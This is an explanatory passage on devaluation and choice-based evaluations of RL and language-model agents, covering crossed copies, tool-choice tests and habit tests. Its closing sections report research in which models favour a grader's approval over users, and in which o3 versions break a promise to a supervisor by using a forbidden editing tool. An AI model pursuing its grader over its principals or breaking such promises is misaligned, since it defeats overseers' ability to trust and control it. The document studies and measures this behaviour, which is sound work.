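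The mean can also hide two kinds of agent. Eight of these ten agents were clearly sensitive to devaluation, while the other two scored close to zero and may have formed habits. Patterson and colleagues give a similar example, in which the mean score was −425 but most agents scored around −450 and some around −250. The evaluator should therefore show every agent's score. A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the mean, and it shrinks as the number of agents grows. Someone who plans to train and use one new agent needs to know how widely individual agents vary. Patterson and colleagues recommend using a tolerance interval for this, which covers a chosen proportion of agents.

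Ten agents may be too few if a small proportion behave very differently. In one simple task, about 5 percent of agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, did very badly. A sample of ten agents will include none of these about 60 percent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Patterson and colleagues needed about 30 agents to estimate the average accurately.

For a large model, even three training runs may be expensive. *What Broke & Why* accepts a single run for some measurements, such as training speed, if repeated measurements within the run vary little, but not for a gain of two percentage points in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that accuracy varied more between runs than with any change made to the data or the training recipe, although the language in which the model reasoned stayed the same across three runs. A devaluation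 score may not be as stable, because the devaluation phase is itself further training.

Crossed copies make each agent more informative because comparing them removes the agent's own preference. Schulz and Scheuber describe their own experiment with sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's actions affected its rewards. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. If the difference in training had no effect, this would happen by chance about once in 65,000 experiments. The result is strong evidence about that model, but other models might respond differently.

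### Total responding beside preference

Preference scores are designed to exclude the overall level of responding, so the evaluator has to report it separately. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, rats favoured the lever for the food that was still attractive in two settings, but not in a third where they had previously eaten junk food. Total pressing did not differ between the settings, so the missing preference was not a floor effect. *The role of serotonin 1B in the representation of outcomes* is harder to interpret because the drug group pressed less overall than the control group (p = 0.003) and its sensitivity to devaluation also developed differently during the test. A difference in press rates would mix these two results.

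An agent's total responding is the share of trials on which it takes either item. This share should fall slightly even after a purely specific change, because the agent will idle on some trials where it would have taken a key. When the chest has lost its value, the log odds of taking the coin instead of idling are therefore a better measure of general decline. In the hall, they were log(46/8) = 1.7 for the untouched copy, log(40/20) = 0.7 for the matched copy and log(55/30) = 0.6 for the chest-devalued copy. Almost all of the general decline came from the extra training. The further rise in idling, from 20 trials to 30, is about what we would expect if the agent had only lost interest in keys.

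This measure also detects a general change that the choice between shell and feather would miss. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* models people's choices with both a temperature and a bias towards acting at all, and attributes their better performance without rewards to a weaker bias. A weaker bias makes an agent idle more, but it lowers the appeal of both items equally, so it does not affect the choice between them.

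The table assumes that the untouched copy took keys and coins about equally often and that the consumption check confirmed the devaluation.

| Preference in the crossed copies | Responding compared with the untouched copy | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each favours the item whose outcome kept its value | About the same | Specific change |
| Each favours the item whose outcome kept its value | Clearly lower | Specific change and general decline |
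| Neither favours an item | Clearly lower | General decline, with no evidence of a specific change |
| Neither favours an item | About the same | Insensitive to devaluation; a habit if the agent knows what each item earns |
| Both favour the same item, one more strongly | Any level | Undecided until the evaluator corrects for temperature or matches the values |
| Too few choices to tell | Close to zero | No conclusion about preference |

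## Using the choice design with language-model agents

A language model that can search files, run code or use other software tools can reduce its responding in ways that a maze agent cannot. It may refuse a job, stop before finishing, produce shorter work or write about something else. Further training may also make it less skilled, so that it tries to use a tool but gets the command wrong.

A general drop in responding can look like a loss of interest in one outcome. If an agent earns credits with a single search tool, and uses it on 180 of 200 jobs before the credits become worthless but on only 120 of 200 afterwards, it may have started refusing more jobs regardless of what they earn.

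### Two tools and two kinds of credit

To tell the difference, the evaluator can give the agent two search tools, called Alder and Birch, that find the same facts in the same number of steps. The agent earns a blue credit for using Alder and a green one for using Birch, and each credit adds 1 point to its reward. In training, the agent gets only one tool per job, alternating between the two, because having a choice might prevent a habit from forming.

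The evaluator then makes the same four copies as for the maze agent. The three that train further do so without the tools, in a program that simply offers credits to accept or decline. In the test, both tools are available, and each job ends as soon as the agent tries to use one, so it never sees a credit. The copies might respond to 200 jobs like this:

| Copy | Alder (blue) | Birch (green) | Refuses | Stops without using a tool | Off-task |
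| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | 94 | 94 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Matched | 80 | 80 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Blue devalued | 30 | 120 | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| Green devalued | 120 | 30 | 22 | 16 | 12 |

Most of the general decline comes from the extra training, since the matched copy uses a tool on 160 jobs instead of 188. The preference between the tools reverses depending on which credit was devalued, a difference of 2.8 in log odds, so that part of the change is specific. If both devalued copies had used each tool on 60 jobs, use of Alder and use of Birch would each have fallen by 36 percent after blue credits lost their value, and the decline would have been general.

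The evaluator should count which tool the agent tries to use, not which jobs it finishes. Suppose a job takes two steps with Alder and six with Birch, and the agent has a 10 percent chance of giving up at each step. It would finish 81 percent of the jobs it started with Alder but only 53 percent of those it started with Birch, which could be mistaken for a loss of interest in green credits. A loss of skill has a similar effect if Birch's commands are harder to write, so a garbled attempt to use Birch should still count as choosing Birch. To see whether the agent's work has become shorter, the evaluator can compare the copies afterwards on complete jobs with one tool.

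### Checks on labels, refusals and general skill

Schulz and Scheuber warn that a language model's score may reflect how it handles the answer format, including the order of the options. The evaluator should therefore list Alder first on half of the jobs and Birch first on the other half. The names need swapping too, since a model may associate "green" with permission or favor one tool's name. The evaluator cannot swap them during the test, because the agent has already learned which name goes with which credit, so other agents have to learn the opposite pairing from the start.

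Schulz and Scheuber also ask researchers to report refusal and off-task rates for each condition, and to recalculate the result using only the responses in which the model did the task. The evaluator needs both because if a copy refuses 180 of 200 jobs and chooses Birch on 15 of the other 20, its preference looks strong, but those 20 jobs may be unusual. For example, the agent might have usually used Alder for jobs about named people and now refuse most of those jobs. The evaluator can see such a pattern if every copy gets the same 200 jobs.

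A test for general damage should use a task that involves neither tools nor credits, such as arithmetic problems. If the copy with devalued blue credits does worse on these than the matched copy, the devaluation phase has probably done more than lower the value of blue credits. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports similar checks on models trained to express a value such as empathy, comparing their refusal rates and their scores on standard question-answering tests with those of the original models. For one model, scores hardly changed on school mathematics problems (−0.01) or on a broad set of exam questions (0.00).

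### A proposed test for habits

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed a devaluation experiment for language-model agents but have not yet run it. It addresses a dispute about why people with compulsions repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. One explanation is that their goal-directed control is weak, and the other is that long repetition has made their habits too strong.

In the proposed experiment, an agent learns from rewards how to respond to various cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The evaluator then devalues the outcome, either silently or by announcement, and tests both copies without feedback. The two explanations predict different results for an agent that keeps responding:

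| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the agent keeps responding | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Its knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Poor | Intact |
| Effect of silencing the link from cue to response | It still keeps responding | It becomes sensitive to devaluation |

The silencing test would be the most informative, because a language model has been trained on text about habits and might reproduce the first two results in the excess-habit column for that reason alone. But silencing requires a network in which habits and goal-directed control are separate enough to identify, and Schulz and Scheuber say that this is rarely true of current networks.

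They also propose a "told copy", which gets no training but reads a written description of it. If the copy behaves like the trained agent, the result could have come from the description alone. The evaluator first has to check, on another task, that the copy can use such a description.

Schulz and Scheuber would check unrelated abilities for general damage and also control for side effects of the training procedure. They suggest training a copy of the agent with the same steps, but using neutral data or rewards that do not depend on the state under study. The agent should also be tested outside its training conditions.

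These controls would catch a lot, but the proposal does not include a second outcome that keeps its value. An agent can solve arithmetic problems as well as before and still be less inclined to work for any reward. The copy trained on neutral data may not reveal this either, because that copy has not lost a reward.

A second outcome could change which explanation the results support. Suppose the agents respond on 90 of 100 trials for each outcome before devaluation, and then respond as follows:

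| Copy | For the devalued outcome | For the outcome that kept its value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief training | 50 | 52 |
| Long training | 86 | 88 |

An evaluator who measured only responding for the devalued outcome would see a large drop after brief training and almost none after long training, as the excess-habit explanation predicts. Measuring both outcomes shows that neither copy reduced its responding specifically for the devalued one. The two copies are therefore about equally insensitive to devaluation, which fits weak goal-directed control better than excess habit. Long training may only have made responding steadier, for example because the agent's entropy had collapsed.

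Silent and stated devaluation need different controls. Silent devaluation changes the network through further training, which can have side effects. An announcement leaves the network unchanged, but it may make the agent more cautious or lead it to conclude that the work is over. An agent that then avoids Alder may also be following what it takes to be an instruction. The matched copy should therefore read an announcement of similar length that leaves both credits at full value. If both methods produce a preference for the other tool, neither side effects of training nor obedience is a good explanation for the whole result.

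A model could even learn what each tool earns within a single conversation. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) sketches a test in which a model tries buttons that change its internal activity, without knowing what each one does, and then repeats its choice or switches. The model would write nothing between choices, or the experimenter would insert fixed text, so that the model could not use its own writing as a guide to its state. The same precaution would help with the two tools, because a model that has just written several times that it will use Alder may continue the pattern.

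### A useless key on one of two equal paths

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a choice to detect an attraction to something useless. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, move through small mazes drawn in text, and instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

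Arghal and colleagues first put a locked door between an agent and its goal, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves took it towards the key. This suggests that the agent was attracted to the key, but the evidence is navigation errors, which an agent that was just bad at mazes would also make.

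They therefore also built a maze with two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. Taking that path cost the agent nothing. They compared about 100 runs with the key to runs in the same maze without it:

| | With the key | Without the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves on a shortest route | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 67.3% | – |

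The agent found its way about equally well in both versions. Arghal and colleagues say the key lowered its success rate, but with this many runs the four-percentage-point gap could easily be chance. The key seems to have affected where the agent went without making it less competent.

It is less clear how strongly it did so. An agent with no preference would pick up the key in at most half of the runs on average, and 67 percent is well above that. But Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the agent took the same path when the key was absent, and it may have favoured that side anyway. Moving the key to the other path in half of the runs would separate a preference for the key from a preference for that side.

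Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because its training data included many descriptions of games. The instructions could also be responsible, since even for mazes without doors they included the rule that keys open doors.

This was a choice test without devaluation, because the key in this maze had never been useful. To add devaluation, an evaluator could train the agent in mazes where keys open doors and coins open gates. One copy of the agent would then learn that doors no longer lead anywhere, and another would learn the same about gates. Both copies would be tested in a maze with a key on one path and a coin on the other. If the first copy took the coin's path more often than the second copy did, the agent's pursuit of keys would depend at least partly on what keys are for.

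### Pleasing the grader or the users

Many language models learn from a grader, an automated process that scores their work. A model may come to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its users or developers want, and nobody can tell the difference from its behaviour as long as the grader rewards what they want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these aims by teaching models that the grader and another party want opposite things.

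Most of their tests used harmless programming style choices, such as whether to build a list in a single expression or with a loop. They trained two copies of a model on about 9,200 invented documents each, including news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single expressions and users preferred loops, while in the other's these preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the score was the difference between their log odds of using a single expression.

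Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about one party at a time. Models trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, changed their style even when the documents described only a European law, because they inferred that the leadership would want them to obey it. Documents that set two parties against each other prevent this. When Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four kinds of task.

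They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tasks, the later versions favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their preferences among those other parties changed much less.

In another test, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its job only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

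| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Less random choices alone cannot explain the rise from 40 percent in the early version to 87 percent in the late one, because they would have pushed the figure further below 50 percent.

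The early version also shows why the second copy matters. Both copies broke the promise much less often than that version had before it read any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the models more honest in general. An evaluator who tested only the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing would have seen promise-breaking fall, and might have concluded that the model acts against what its grader rewards.

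Højmark and colleagues controlled for only some of the other general changes. They left out garbled responses and those without a valid solution, such as refusals, and the trend in coding style remained when they put the garbled ones back. But they did not compare the trained copies with the original models on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so they could have missed some side effects.

Later versions of o3 also mentioned the invented preferences more often in their reasoning, which could have made them look more interested in the grader. The trend remained among responses that recalled the preferences correctly, but on ten of the 14 tasks, at most 1.1 percent of the early version's responses did so. All four versions came from one training run, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other models.

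The two copies resemble crossed copies, but neither party's approval loses any value. The documents change which style earns whose approval, much as Fresno and colleagues swapped the foods between their rats' levers. Suppose the grader's approval is worth *g* to a model, the users' approval is worth *u*, and *b* is the model's own liking for single expressions. With temperature *T*, its log odds of using one are

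(*b* + *g* − *u*)/*T* if the grader prefers single expressions and users prefer loops, and
(*b* − *g* + *u*)/*T* if the preferences are reversed.

The difference is 2(*g* − *u*)/*T*. The model's own taste cancels out, as it does with crossed copies, but so does any value the two approvals share. A model that values both approvals highly and equally therefore scores zero, as does a model that values neither.

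A devaluation test could tell these two models apart. Both copies would learn that the grader prefers single expressions and users prefer loops. The first would then learn that the grader's scores no longer count, and the second that no user will see the code. The log odds of writing a single expression rather than a loop would be (*b* − *u*)/*T* for the first copy and (*b* + *g*)/*T* for the second, a difference of (*g* + *u*)/*T*. If each approval is worth 1 and the temperature is 1, the difference is 2, whereas Højmark and colleagues' score would be 0.
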